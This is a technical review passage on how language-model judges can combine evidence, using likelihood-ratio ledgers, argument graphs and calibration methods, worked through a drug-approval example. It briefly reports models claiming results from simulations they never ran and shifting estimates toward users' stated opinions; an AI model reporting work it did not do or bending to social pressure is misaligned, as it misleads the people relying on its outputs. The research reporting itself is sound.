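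Newer models can do much better. Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments, so that models could not rely on facts from their training. They gave each model the prior, the rules linking proteins to results, and the results so far, then asked for the probability of each class. Every model's answers soon drifted far from the correct ones without reasoning, but recent open models came close to the exact answer when reasoning was switched on.

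In a harder version that required a simulation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did badly when it could not run code, and Filbry and colleagues found that models gave results from simulations they had never run. With a code tool, Gemini matched the correct calculation. A good current model can therefore combine ratios that somebody gives it, though a program can do this with less computation. The study didn't test whether a model can estimate how often approved drugs come from defective factories.

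Filbry and colleagues also found a problem with collecting probabilities in separate conversations, as Murphy did for the two scores. They looked for sets of answers that break the rules of probability, such as 60% and 50% for two outcomes that cannot both happen. In most tests, models broke the rules across separate conversations in more than half of the scenarios. Within a single conversation, Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 10% of scenarios and Gemma 4 31B in one out of 30.

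One way to get the benefits of both is to ask for the probabilities separately, so that the model can't adjust one to suit another, and then put them all into one conversation and have it correct any that conflict. It should do this before it sees the total.

### Updating under social pressure

A judge reads evidence alongside people's opinions about it. In *BASIL*, Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025) separated the effects of the two. They asked each model for four probabilities: the prior probability of the outcome, the probability of the evidence if the outcome happened, the probability of the evidence if it did not, and the probability of the outcome given the evidence. They used Bayes' rule to calculate the fourth from the first three, then compared the result with the model's own answer. They then asked the last question again, first adding a statement that a named third party believed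 in the outcome, and then with the statement coming from the user instead. The tasks were forecasting how conversations would end and judging whether actions were moral or culturally acceptable.

Even without any added opinion, the models' stated answers were far from what their numbers implied. When asked directly for a percentage, GPT-4o-mini had a root-mean-square error of 20 percentage points and Mistral 7B had one of 45. A judge that fills in a ledger correctly may still give a verdict that doesn't follow from it, so the program should calculate the verdict.

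When the user gave an opinion, the answers moved further towards it. The average shift in log odds was 0.15 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 0.40 for GPT-4o-mini, 0.64 for Mistral 7B and 1.16 for the smallest Llama model. In the drug example, a shift of 0.66 would raise the chance of approval from 26% to 40% and reverse the decision. If Mistral's average shift held in that example, a user who told it "I believe the drug will win approval" might move its estimate to 39%, just short of investing.

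For GPT-4o-mini, most of the shift (0.32 out of 0.40) appeared even when the opinion came from a third party. This matters for a judge because advocates are third parties who state beliefs. Atwell and colleagues treat some response to an opinion as reasonable, since the person who holds it may know something. But an advocate's opinion is assigned, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Social pressure from an opinion sometimes made the models look more rational. If a model had moved too little in response to the evidence, the opinion accidentally pushed it closer to the correct answer. If it had moved too far, the error usually grew. A developer who measures only the average error could miss the effect, because the increases and decreases in error can cancel out.

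Atwell and colleagues also trained the smallest Llama model towards the answers that followed from its own numbers. One method cut the shift from 1.16 to 0.78, but 0.66 of what remained came from the third party's opinion, which had almost no effect before the training. That would make the method a poor choice for a judge of advocates. It is easier to leave all opinions out of the prompt that asks for the two probabilities.

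### Invented precision

The numbers in a ledger are guesses, as critics point out. Nobody knows that exactly 5% of approved drugs come from factories with such defects, and 26% looks more exact than the guesses behind it. A judge that weighs the same evidence in prose also relies on guesses, but the reader can't see them.

The judge can show its uncertainty by giving each ratio a range. Suppose it estimates that the trial's ratio could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction, management's by 1.1, the defects' by 2 and the rival's delay by 1.2. If every error ran in the same direction, the chance of approval could be anywhere from 8% to 58%. Independent errors are unlikely to line up this way, so if the errors are independent, the judge can square the logarithm of each factor, add the squares and take the square root, which gives 0.83. The total log odds are then −1.07 ± 0.83, which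 puts the chance of approval between 13% and 44%.

This range includes the firm's threshold of 40%, and about 70% of the summed squares comes from the ratio for the factory defects. If the judge could settle that ratio at 1/8, the range would narrow to between 18% and 35%, and the firm would stay out at either end. The factory-defect ratio therefore deserves more research. If the firm has to decide today, it should still act on the central estimate.

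With enough past cases, a developer can also check whether the judge's ratios are calibrated. Noé, Nautsch and colleagues (2025), in *The distribution of calibrated likelihood functions on the probability-likelihood Aitchison simplex*, define a set of log likelihood ratios (LLRs) as calibrated if "the LLR of the LLR is the LLR". This means a judge should give a ratio of 3 three times as often when the claim is true as when it is false. For example, if the judge gave the trial evidence a ratio of 3 for 30 out of 100 drugs that won approval, it should have done so for about 10 out of 100 drugs that did not.

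### Ratios chosen to fit a conclusion

A model that has already produced an estimate of 50% can fill in whatever ratios lead to it. To make this harder, the system should record the probabilities before anyone calculates the total, and it should hide the advocates' figures from the judge. Where possible, the probabilities should come from records, such as the share of previously approved drugs that came from factories with open defects. Asking for two probabilities instead of one ratio also gives the advocates specific numbers to dispute. An advocate who thinks 1/8 is too harsh has to argue that the 5% is too low or the 40% too high.

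These precautions don't make the ratios accurate. Cao and colleagues had a language model review AuditForecast's factors on share-price questions after the outcomes were known. It judged that 73% of the factors pointed in the right direction and 66% were about the right size, with overstatement much more common than understatement. These figures are rough, because the reviewer had hindsight and a sound ratio can still point the wrong way in a single case. But they suggest that developers should be suspicious of very large ratios.

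### Dependence between items

The judge can condition on earlier items only if it identifies how the items are connected. Twenty items form 190 pairs, and a model is unlikely to check them all carefully. Grouping items by source removes the worst repetition, and the judge can then focus on connections between the groups with the most weight.

Connected items can also be stronger evidence together than separately. If the managers already knew about the defects and stayed confident, perhaps because they had a plan for repairs, their confidence would have a likelihood ratio above 1.1, and tempering would wrongly shrink it.

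When the judge can't tell whether two items are independent, it should calculate the verdict both ways. A judge that didn't know where the news report got its information would give 26% if the report describes the same trial and 51% if it describes an independent one. The firm would know that its decision depends on the source of one article, which it could probably check with a phone call. A ledger is less suited to arguments that attack other arguments than graph formulas, which can represent those attacks directly.

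### Evidence that neither side supplied

A ledger adds up only the items in it, and AuditForecast left out some relevant factors that it had found. For forecasts resolving on one day in April 2026, news of a ceasefire involving Iran had driven a broad rise in share prices. The search summaries often mentioned this news, but only about half of the forecasts listed it as a factor. A developer can reduce such omissions by having a program list every item in the shared file and requiring the judge to give each one an entry, even if the ratio is 1. An agent without a side to argue can then search for evidence missing from the file.

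An advocate's silence can be evidence too. Suppose that 80% of drugs that win approval have a clean safety review, compared with 50% of those that don't, and that the advocate for approval would always cite a clean review if one existed. If the advocate doesn't cite one, the likelihood ratio is 0.2/0.5, or 0.4, and the chance of approval falls from 26% to 12%. But if the advocate never looked for a review, the ratio is 1, so the judge needs a record of the advocate's searches before entering a ratio for the silence in the ledger.

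## Computing the verdict from a graph of arguments

A ledger has no separate row for a rebuttal. If the advocate for approval replies that the company has repaired its factory, the judge has to revise the ratio for the defects, and a reader can't see how much the reply mattered. An argument graph gives the reply its own node, with an arrow to the argument it attacks, and a formula calculates the reply's effect on the claim.

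### Arguments, arrows and strengths

The usual kind of graph is a quantitative bipolar argumentation framework (QBAF). It has four parts:

- **Arguments.** One of them, the root, is the claim itself.
- **Attacks.** These are arrows from one argument to another that it weakens.
- **Supports.** These are arrows from one argument to another that it strengthens.
- **Base strengths.** Each argument has a number from 0 to 1 for how strong it is before anything attacks or supports it. The root's base strength plays the role of a prior.

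A formula, which researchers call a semantics, turns base strengths into final strengths. Arguments with no incoming arrows keep their base strength, and the calculation works from them towards the root. This works only if the graph has no loops. If there is a loop, such as two arguments that attack each other, a program has to keep updating the strengths until they settle. *Double Rectified Linear Unit-based Modular Semantics for Quantitative Bipolar Argumentation Framework* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the strengths never settle.

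Han, Xiong and Ma (2026), in *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making*, set out two common formulas. In both, b is an argument's base strength, a₁, a₂ and so on are the final strengths of its attackers, and s₁, s₂ and so on are those of its supporters. DF-QuAD (discontinuity-free quantitative argumentation debate) starts with a difference between two products:

D = (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)… − (1 − s₁)(1 − s₂)…

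Each product shrinks as the arguments on that side become stronger or more numerous, and equals 1 if there are none. D is therefore positive when the supporters are stronger. The final strength is:

- b + (1 − b)D if D is positive, so D is the share of the gap between b and 1 that the supporters close
- b + bD if D is negative, so the attackers remove that share of b

Quadratic energy uses sums instead of products:

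E = (s₁ + s₂ + …) − (a₁ + a₂ + …)

h = E² / (1 + E²)

The final strength is b + (1 − b)h if E is positive and b − bh if E is negative. Because E is squared, a narrow lead changes the strength very little. An E of 1 moves it half of the way from b to 1, but an E of 0.2 moves it only 4% of the way.

### The drug example as a graph

Suppose the claim that the drug will win approval starts at 0.5, and a language model rates the supporting items at 0.7 for the trial result (A1), 0.7 for the news report (A2) and 0.1 for management's confidence (A3). It rates the attacking items at 0.85 for the factory defects (B1) and 0.15 for the rival's delay (B2).

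With DF-QuAD, D is 0.15 × 0.85 − 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.9, or 0.0465, and the claim's final score is 0.523. With quadratic energy, E is 1.5 − 1.0, h is 0.2, and the final score is 0.60. Systems of this kind usually classify a claim as true if it scores 0.5 or above, so both formulas predict approval.

A graph protects against double counting no better than a ledger does. Without the news report, which duplicates A1, DF-QuAD gives 0.429 and quadratic energy gives 0.48, and both verdicts change to false.

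A developer might try to fix this by drawing the arrow from the news report to the trial result, which it confirms, instead of to the claim. With DF-QuAD, the trial result then rises from 0.7 to 0.91, but the claim still ends at 0.523. Quadratic energy gives the claim 0.495, close to its score without the report. The safe course is to merge the two items before calculating anything.

The graph is more useful when one argument attacks another, because a reader can see exactly how much the reply changes the claim's score. Suppose an engineer's statement that the company has repaired the factory attacks B1 with a strength of 0.6. Under DF-QuAD, B1 falls from 0.85 to 0.34 and the claim rises from 0.429 to 0.65. Under quadratic energy, B1 falls only to 0.63 and the claim ends at 0.50, so the reply raises the claim by 22 points under one formula and 2 under the other.

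### The formula as a weighting decision

Alfano and colleagues show how much the formulas' results can differ on a graph with only four arguments. The claim, about AI's effect on jobs, starts at 0.5. One attacker has a strength of 0.9, and two supporters have strengths of 0.1 and 0.2. DF-QuAD gives the claim 0.19, quadratic energy gives it 0.37, and a third, Euler-based formula gives it 0.41. The arguments and their starting strengths are the same each time, so a developer's choice of formula partly determines how the judge weighs evidence.

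The formulas also give different results for decisive evidence. Suppose regulators announce that they have refused the drug, which is an attack of strength 1. The chance of approval should fall to about zero. In the graph without the news report, DF-QuAD's first product becomes 0, but the supporters' product is still 0.27, so the claim's strength falls only to 0.365. With quadratic energy, it falls to 0.20. A judge that uses either formula needs a separate rule for facts that settle the question.

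Repetition can also distort the verdict. If the advocate for approval splits management's confidence into three arguments of strength 0.1, the claim's strength returns to 0.5 under quadratic energy and the verdict becomes true. Under DF-QuAD, this takes nine such arguments.

Alfano and colleagues object to some behaviour that would be correct for probabilities. Under quadratic energy, 102 attackers and 100 supporters, all of strength 1, have the same effect as two attackers and no supporters. Alfano and colleagues consider this a flaw because the first case is almost balanced, and they propose formulas that change the claim's strength less when the sides are nearly equal. Under Bayes' rule, however, only the difference between the two sides matters if all the items are independent and equally strong. Their proposal also includes a parameter that sets how much attackers and supporters count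 relative to the base strength, which at least makes that choice explicit.

The MLP-based formula in their comparison, named after a type of neural network called a multi-layer perceptron, is close to the ledger of likelihood ratios. It adds the supporters' strengths to the log odds of the base strength, subtracts the attackers' strengths, and converts the total back to a number between 0 and 1. The calculation is the same as the ledger's, except that it uses strengths instead of the logarithms of the ratios. But a strength can't exceed 1, so no single argument can multiply or divide the odds by more than about 2.7, even though the factory defects should divide them by 8.

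| Calculation | All five items | Without the news report |
|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.52 | 0.43 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| MLP-based | 0.62 | 0.45 |
| Likelihood ratios | 51% (report counted in full) | 26% |

All three graph formulas give the claim a strength above 0.4 even without the duplicate. If the firm read that strength as a probability, it would invest when it should stay out. The final strength only ranks claims from weak to strong. To turn it into a probability, a developer would have to compare past strengths with outcomes, as with any other uncalibrated score.

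### Letting one item defeat another

Adding strengths makes little sense when two items contradict each other, because at most one of them can be true. If an anonymous source says that the factory has defects and an inspector says that it has none, the judge should decide which report to believe. Grounded semantics is a method for this. It accepts or rejects each item instead of giving it a strength:

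1. Accept every item that nothing attacks.
2. Reject every item that an accepted item attacks.
3. Accept any item whose attackers are all out.
4. Repeat until nothing changes.

A contradiction between two items doesn't determine which one attacks the other, so Han and colleagues' method, Qlt-Arg, uses credibility to decide. A model scores each item's credibility, and the more credible item attacks the less credible one. If they tie, neither attacks. If the inspector's report scores 0.9 and the anonymous report scores 0.6, the judge rejects the anonymous report. If a travel record that scores 0.95 then shows that the inspector went to a different factory, the record defeats the inspector's report, and the judge accepts the anonymous report again.

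The method can't weigh the trial result against the factory defects, because both can be true. It also treats a narrow lead in credibility like a wide one, so an item scored 0.61 completely defeats an item scored 0.60. Han and colleagues soften this by having a final model read all the evidence, the credibility scores and a list of the accepted items before it answers.

In one of their cases, the question was whether a very spicy pepper had burned a hole through a man's esophagus. A CNET headline described a burn, but according to the text of the same report, vomiting caused the tear. A model that read the passages without the labels answered yes. The credibility model scored the text at 0.62 and the headline at 0.40, so the text defeated the headline, and the final model correctly answered no.

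### How much the graph contributes to accuracy

ArgLLM (argumentative LLM), a 2025 design, uses a single language model to build the graph. The model writes one argument for the claim and one against it, and in deeper versions it adds one argument supporting and one attacking each of those. It then scores its own arguments, and DF-QuAD calculates the verdict. Because every claim gets the same number of arguments on each side, only the scores, not the shape of the graph, carry information about whether the claim is true.

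Han and colleagues developed a different method, Qnt-Arg, for debates that have already taken place. For each speaker in a transcript, an agent writes an argument from that speaker's point of view and labels it as supporting or attacking the claim. In the deeper version, each agent also adds one supporting and one attacking argument aimed at the first layer of arguments. A model separately scores whether each argument is valid and whether it bears on its target, and the formula multiplies the two scores. The claim's base strength comes from another model, Perplexity Decider, which returns probabilities for a fixed set of answers.

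They tested this on 2,186 yes-or-no cases from six datasets. The questions included who won a debate, whether a reply changed an online poster's mind, how the US Supreme Court ruled, and what Wikipedia editors decided to do with an article. DeepSeek-V4-Flash wrote and scored the arguments.

| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| ArgLLM, two layers | 64.64% |
| Speaker graph, claim starts at 0.5, one combined score per argument | 72.37% |
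| DeepSeek answers directly | 74.38% |
| Speaker graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 74.75% |
| DeepSeek reads the finished graph and decides | 75.07% |
| Speaker graph, claim starts at DeepSeek's estimate | 75.30% |
| Majority of five direct DeepSeek answers | 76.44% |
| Perplexity Decider answers directly | 76.99% |
| Speaker graph, claim starts at Decider's estimate | 78.41% |

The full method scores four points higher than a direct answer from DeepSeek, but most of that gain comes from Decider. Decider alone scores 76.99%, so the graph adds 1.42 points, or 31 cases out of 2,186. Removing Decider's estimate and starting the claim at 0.5 lowers the score by 3.66 points. With only DeepSeek available, the graph does worse than asking DeepSeek five times and taking the majority answer.

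The second layer of arguments contributes almost nothing. A graph with one layer scored 78.32%, getting only two fewer cases right than the deeper version. This is disappointing because the main reason to use a graph instead of a ledger is that it can represent attacks on other arguments.

The graph helped when Decider was unsure. When Decider was at least 80% confident, the graph corrected 25 errors and introduced 33. A developer could therefore use the graph only when a direct estimate falls near the middle.

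Two other comparisons are more encouraging. The simplest speaker graph beat ArgLLM by almost eight points with the same kind of scoring and the same neutral start, probably because its arguments came from a real debate and the speakers weren't evenly split by design. The formula was also more accurate than DeepSeek, by 78.41% to 75.07%, when both used the same graph and the same starting estimate. DeepSeek's answers were less accurate than the starting estimate it was given. A program should therefore calculate the verdict, as with a ledger.

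In most of these datasets, the question is who persuaded an audience or a panel, not whether a claim is true. Speakers' arguments are direct evidence about persuasion but may be much weaker evidence about whether a factory has defects. Han and colleagues' tests on fact verification are more relevant to factual questions like that.

### Credibility labels in fact verification

Han and colleagues compared several methods on three sets of factual claims, giving each method the same five or ten retrieved passages. Formulas that add argument strengths did badly. ArgRAG, an earlier method, builds a graph from retrieved passages and starts every argument at a strength of 0.5. With ten passages, it was right on 62.3% of claims from the AVeriTeC dataset, while DeepSeek was right on 78.0% when it read the passages directly.

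With ten passages, Qlt-Arg's credibility scores and acceptance labels raised accuracy from 78.2% to 80.3% on CONFACT, a dataset of claims with conflicting sources, but lowered it slightly on the other two datasets. The labels usually didn't distinguish between passages, because grounded semantics accepted every passage for 73% of the claims in CONFACT and 94% of those in DeepFact-Bench, one of the other two datasets.

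Han and colleagues therefore added a step they call filtering, although it doesn't delete any evidence. If grounded semantics rejects at least one passage, the claim goes to Qlt-Arg. Otherwise DeepSeek reads the passages without labels. Filtering improved on DeepSeek alone in all six tests, by 0.2 to 3.1 points. The team chose the rule after analysing results on these datasets, so the gains could be smaller on new claims.

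How much the acceptance labels help also depends on whether credibility scores accompany them. On CONFACT, DeepSeek scored 78.2% with neither, 78.5% with credibility scores alone, 76.7% with labels alone and 80.3% with both. A judge that receives a list of accepted items should therefore also receive the credibility scores that explain why they were accepted.

### Combining graphs from several models

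A single model may miss an important argument, so some systems merge graphs from several models. In *MArgE* (Ng, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), three small open models each wrote up to three arguments for or against a claim, with no side assigned. GPT-4o-mini scored the arguments, and DF-QuAD calculated the verdict from the combined graph. The three test sets had 500 claims each.

| Method | Common misconceptions | Multi-step questions | Medicine |
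|---|---|---|---|
| Majority of the three small models | 72.4% | 64.2% | 57.0% |
| Combined graph, claim starts at 0.5 | 71.5% | 69.5% | 58.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 80.2% | 79.4% | 76.0% |
| Combined two-layer graph, claim starts at GPT-4o-mini's score | 83.7% | 80.4% | 73.3% |

The starting estimate matters most here too. Across settings, having GPT-4o-mini score the claim itself raised accuracy by about 13 points. With that score, the graph was more accurate than GPT-4o-mini alone on two datasets, by 3.5 points and 1 point, but 2.7 points less accurate on medicine, where the small models probably knew too little to write useful arguments.

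The combined graph was steadier than a debate, where accuracy depended on which model defended the correct answer. Ng and colleagues also had two of the small models debate, one arguing for the correct answer and the other against it, with GPT-4o-mini as judge. On the misconceptions dataset, with Phi speaking first, the judge was right 84% of the time when Llama defended the correct answer and 59% when Phi did. A graph of both models' arguments scored about 82% without assigning sides, but it needed about eight times as much input to GPT-4o-mini because the system sent each argument for scoring separately.

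Several models are likely to make the same point, so Ng and colleagues tried merging arguments with similar meanings. This lowered accuracy by 0.8 points on average. Gorur, Rago and Toni (2026), in *Retrieval- and Argumentation-Enhanced Multi-Agent LLMs for Judgmental Forecasting*, also merge similar arguments, but only if they support or attack the same target. The merged argument gets the average of the original strengths. In the drug example, this would combine the trial result and the news report into one argument with a strength of 0.7 and produce the correct graph. However, similar wording doesn't prove that two arguments share a source.

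Gorur and colleagues tested their method on questions from two forecasting sites. Averaging strengths usually worked better than keeping the highest one, and agents that drew on different newspapers often improved each other, but some combinations did worse than either member. On questions from Good Judgment Open, two-layer graphs from Llama-3 and Mixtral were right 63% and 56% of the time when the claim's starting strength was 0.5. Their combination was right 43% of the time with that starting strength, and 74% of the time when the models estimated it. These are percentages of correct yes-or-no answers, so they don't show whether a strength of 0.7 corresponds to a 70% chance.

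### Training a model through the formula

If the scores contain most of the information, better scores should give better verdicts. In *Neurosymbolic Learning for Inference-Time Argumentation*, Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2026) train a model to produce better scores. Their system writes arguments for and against a claim, scores each one and uses DF-QuAD to compute the claim's strength. It labels the claim false if the strength is 1/3 or below, true if it is 2/3 or above and uncertain in between.

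No dataset lists the correct strength of every argument, so training uses only the correct verdict. The target is 1 for a true claim, 0.5 for an uncertain one and 0 for a false one. The error is the squared difference between the target and the claim's final strength. DF-QuAD is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a small change in each argument's score would change the error, and adjust the scoring model accordingly. For example, if a true claim's final strength is too low, training raises the scores of its supporters and lowers those of its attackers.

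Freedman and colleagues also use reinforcement learning to train the model that writes the arguments. A set of arguments earns the full reward of 100 if it leads to the correct verdict. If the verdict is wrong, the reward is lower the further the claim's final strength is from the threshold. For example, the arguments earn 0 if a true claim ends at 1/3 instead of 2/3.

The experiments used Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on 750 claims divided equally between the three verdicts. The untrained graph was right 58.5% of the time, compared with 63.5% when the same model answered directly. Training the scoring model raised the graph's accuracy to 67.7%, slightly above the 65.9% of a model trained to answer directly. On AVeriTeC, where the score averages accuracy over the three verdicts, the best trained graph reached 47.1% and the best direct model 48.5%. Training the writer helped only a little,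 and using the trained writer and scorer together did no better than using the trained scorer alone.

Accurate verdicts didn't always come with sensible argument scores. Freedman and colleagues had GPT-5 write sets of arguments in descending order of quality, then checked whether the models' scores followed that order. The untrained model's scores had a rank correlation of 0.88 with that order, where 1 is perfect agreement. The scoring model with the best result on the 750 claims had a correlation of only 0.71. Extra training on the ordering raised the correlation to 0.92, but accuracy on the claims fell from 67.7% to 58.4%. A trained judge can reach the right verdict by giving a poor argument a high score, which is a serious problem if people use the scores to see which evidence mattered.

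The scores still determine the verdict exactly, unlike a written explanation that a model adds after it has decided. But the scores come from a neural network, and the formula doesn't explain why an argument got 0.8 instead of 0.3. The arguments in this system also come from the model's own knowledge, without retrieved evidence, so a high score doesn't mean anyone has checked the facts.

### Contesting a strength

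A person who disagrees with the verdict can change one number and recalculate. In the drug example without the news report, an engineer might think that a strength of 0.85 is too high for the argument about factory defects because the company can fix them in a month. If she lowers it to 0.6, the claim's DF-QuAD score rises from 0.429 to 0.535, and the verdict changes to true. No language model has to run again, so the difference comes entirely from her correction.

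She can also ask what it would take to change the verdict. *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation* (Kampik, Yin and colleagues, 2026) defines an explanation as a set of changes to base strengths that produces a desired result. The person chooses which strengths may change, and a program looks for a set with a small total change. The table shows the value each item in the drug example would need, on its own, to raise the claim to 0.5.

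| Item | Strength now | Needed with DF-QuAD | Needed with quadratic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, trial result | 0.70 | 0.86 | 0.90 |
| A3, management's confidence | 0.10 | 0.58 | 0.30 |
| B1, factory defects | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| B2, rival's delay | 0.15 | No value is enough | No value is enough |

With DF-QuAD, the verdict depends mainly on the trial result and the factory defects, so a reviewer should check those two scores first. Arguing about the rival's delay can't change the verdict under either formula. In larger graphs the search is harder, and Kampik and colleagues' method doesn't always find a set of changes even when one exists.

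A correction can also make the verdict worse. In one of Han and colleagues' cases, a debate on whether competitive sports should accept performance-enhancing drugs, Decider put the probability that the side in favour would gain more audience support at 0.385. The graph raised this to 0.526, which gave the right verdict. Part of the increase came from two rebuttals arguing that the opponents' emotional stories proved little and wouldn't win over undecided voters. Without those rebuttals the figure was 0.492, so a reviewer who rejected them would have made the verdict wrong. Across all the debates in that dataset, the graph and Decider alone were each right 60% of the time.

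Someone who wants a particular verdict can also use a table like the one above to find which number they could most easily dispute to get it. Reviewers who change a strength should therefore have to cite new evidence, as a judge should when it revises a probability, and the system should record both the old and new strengths. In the drug example, a repair schedule from the factory would be a good reason to lower B1.

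## Calibrating the judge's stated confidence

A judge can give a claim a score of 0.6 using a ledger, an argument graph or prose. The firm can compare that score with its 40% threshold only if the judge's scores are calibrated. A developer can check the calibration on past cases and rescale the scores if they are off, but rescaling can't separate true claims from false ones if the judge gives both the same score.

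### Measuring calibration and discrimination

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). The developer sorts past answers into bins by stated confidence, such as 60% to 70%, and compares the average confidence in each bin with the share of answers that were right:

ECE = sum over bins of (answers in bin / all answers) × |share right − average confidence|

The expected calibration error (ECE) depends on how the confidence scores are binned. Suppose a judge states 62% confidence in half its claims and 68% in the rest, and 50% of the first group and 80% of the second are true. A single bin from 60% to 70% has an average confidence of 65%, and 65% of its claims are true, so the ECE is 0. With a separate bin for each group, the ECE is 0.12. Small bins also add error by chance. If a perfectly calibrated judge gives 20 answers at 70% confidence, the share that are correct will differ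 from 70% by about 8 percentage points on average.

Radharapu, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating LLM Judges*, rely mainly on the Kuiper statistic because it needs no bins. To compute it, they sort the answers by confidence and keep a running total of outcome minus confidence, divided by the number of answers. The statistic is the highest value of that total minus the lowest, so a long run of overconfident answers produces a large value. They also weight each answer by its confidence, because users are more likely to act on confident answers.

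Neither measure reflects discrimination, which is how well a judge separates true claims from false ones. The table compares three judges on 100 claims, half of them true.

| Judge | Stated probability | Share that prove true | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always says 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident | 90% or 10% | 70% or 30% | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Overconfident, after correction | 70% or 30% | 70% or 30% | 0 | 0.21 |

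The second judge has the same Brier score as the first, but a developer can improve the second judge's score by replacing its 90% answers with 70% and its 10% answers with 30%. One measure of discrimination is the chance that a judge gives a random true claim a higher probability than a random false one, with ties counting as half. This chance is 50% for the first judge and 70% for the second, with or without the correction.

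A correction that keeps the probabilities in the same order can't improve discrimination. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested this on five judges that scored chatbot answers. Rescaling the scores raised their correlation with the reference scores by about 23% on average, but barely changed how well the judges picked the best of four answers to the same prompt.

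### Four ways to obtain a probability

The simplest way to get the judge's confidence is to ask it to state a probability in its reply. Some models also let developers read token probabilities, the probabilities the model assigns to each possible next piece of text. If the judge has to reply "A" or "B", the developer can calculate its confidence in "A" by dividing the probability of "A" by the total for both letters.

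Landesberg compared these two methods on 490 pairs of answers, where the judge had to say which answer was better. Each cell in the table shows the average probability that answer A was better, followed by how often it was.

| Range | Asked in words | Token probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0–20% | 17%, 12% | 3%, 31% |
| 20–40% | 29%, 41% | 31%, 57% |
| 40–60% | 43%, 53% | 50%, 38% |
| 60–80% | 69%, 46% | 69%, 36% |
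| 80–100% | 88%, 76% | 98%, 61% |
| Mean error | 0.12 | 0.27 |

Asking the judge to state its confidence in words was clearly better than using token probabilities, but the middle range of stated confidence carried little information. Answer A was better less often when the stated confidence in it was about 69% than when it was about 43%. The mean errors also weight every bin equally, whereas expected calibration error (ECE) weights each bin by its number of pairs. Most of the token probabilities fell in the two outer bins, where the errors were 0.29 and 0.37, so their ECE is probably worse than 0.27.

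Landesberg's explanation is that a model told to output a single letter is very confident in its choice even when the choice is wrong. The problem should be worse for a judge that reasons first, because it has usually named the winner in its reasoning before it writes the letter.

Training can make token probabilities more useful. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model to revise another model's forecasts, and took each revised forecast from the small model's probability of answering "yes". The training penalised poor Brier scores, and revision improved the score from 0.1517 to 0.1375.

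A third method is to run the judge many times and use the share of runs that reach the same verdict as its confidence. The fourth is a linear probe, a simple formula that predicts from a model's internal activations whether its verdict is right. Radharapu and colleagues trained probes on activations from the end of the judge's response, using thousands of labelled comparisons between pairs of answers, and fitted them to minimise the Brier score. The table shows the ECE of each method for a judge running on Llama 70B. The first two columns cover held-out test cases from the training datasets, and the last two cover datasets the probe was not trained on.

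| Method | Correctness | Human preference | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asked in words | 0.131 | 0.121 | 0.145 | 0.045 |
| Share of ten runs that agree | 0.202 | 0.223 | 0.224 | 0.041 |
| Probe | 0.025 | 0.047 | 0.077 | 0.067 |

The probe did best on three datasets and worst on RewardBench, where the questions are easier. Judges are right more often there, so their high stated confidence happens to match their accuracy, while the probe's estimates remain cautious. Another judge, a Llama 8B model trained for judging, had an ECE of 0.007 on RewardBench and 0.263 on JudgeBench when asked to state its confidence. Testing it only on RewardBench would have made it look almost perfectly calibrated.

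Running the judge ten times takes about ten times as much compute and measures only consistency, so a judge that makes the same mistake every time scores 100%. A probe takes little compute to run, but it needs the model's activations, which companies usually don't provide for models offered only through an API. For those models, asking the judge to state its confidence in words is the practical starting point.

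### Changes in wording and format

The way a developer asks for a probability also affects the one the model states. Jhang (2026), in *Hearsay or Fact?*, gave models short everyday scenarios, each with a conclusion. In one, the ground was wet and umbrellas were open, and the conclusion was that it had rained. The models stated the probability of the conclusion before and after reading one more sentence, which people had labelled as making the conclusion more or less likely. For example, news of a water-splashing festival nearby makes rain less likely.

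Jhang introduced the new sentence with either "Here is something else you learned" or "Someone said that". In all 15 set-ups, the models moved in the right direction on average, by 16 to 29 percentage points. In 13 of them, "Someone said that" reduced the movement by 2 to 9 points. In the set-ups where Jhang checked for reversals, this wording also made the models more likely to move the wrong way, whereas a sensible discount for hearsay would only make the movement smaller.

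Jhang also asked the models for five possible probabilities with a weight for each, and took the weighted average. This cut the share of answers at the extremes of the scale by 7 to 39 percentage points. In some set-ups it also reduced the models' response to the new sentence, by up to 14 points. The labels give only the direction of each change, so we can't tell from this study which format produced changes of the right size.

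A correction to the judge's stated confidence that was fitted to one prompt may be wrong for another. A developer should collect past cases judged with the same prompt wording, answer format and model as the live judge, and repeat the calibration check after changing any of them.

### Platt scaling and extremizing

Platt scaling turns a stated probability p into a corrected probability q:

log [q/(1−q)] = a × log [p/(1−p)] + b

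If b is 0, this equals q = pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1−p)ᵃ). A slope a above 1 moves probabilities away from 50% to correct a judge that hedges, while a slope below 1 moves them towards 50% to correct an overconfident one. The constant b lowers every answer if the judge says "yes" too readily, or raises every answer if it says "yes" too rarely. The developer chooses the a and b that best fit past outcomes.

Extremizing combines n forecasts and pushes the result away from 50%:

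log [q/(1−q)] = d × (1/n) × (sum of log [pᵢ/(1−pᵢ)])

Alur and colleagues show that this is the same as averaging the log odds and then applying Platt scaling with slope d and intercept b = 0. They fix the slope at √3 (about 1.73), a value from earlier theoretical work, to avoid fitting it to their own test questions.

In the drug example, extremizing with a slope of √3 moves the logarithmic pool of the advocates' figures from 56% to 60%, further from the 26% that the evidence supports. Extremizing can only move a forecast away from 50%, so it worsens any forecast that is on the wrong side of 50%.

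It can also make a correct forecast wrong. The same slope changes 26% to 14%, so a firm with a threshold of 25% would wrongly stay out.

With b at 0, the formula also treats 50% as the neutral point, which is wrong for rare events. Suppose only 10% of similar drugs win approval and a hedging judge says 30%. The judge has found evidence for approval, but a slope of √3 lowers its answer to 19%. Setting b to (1 − a) times the log odds of 10% instead pushes the answer away from the 10% base rate, to 54%.

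### The same slope with opposite results

Two studies applied a slope of √3 to forecasts on ForecastBench questions, and got opposite results.

| | Alur and colleagues | Yuan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
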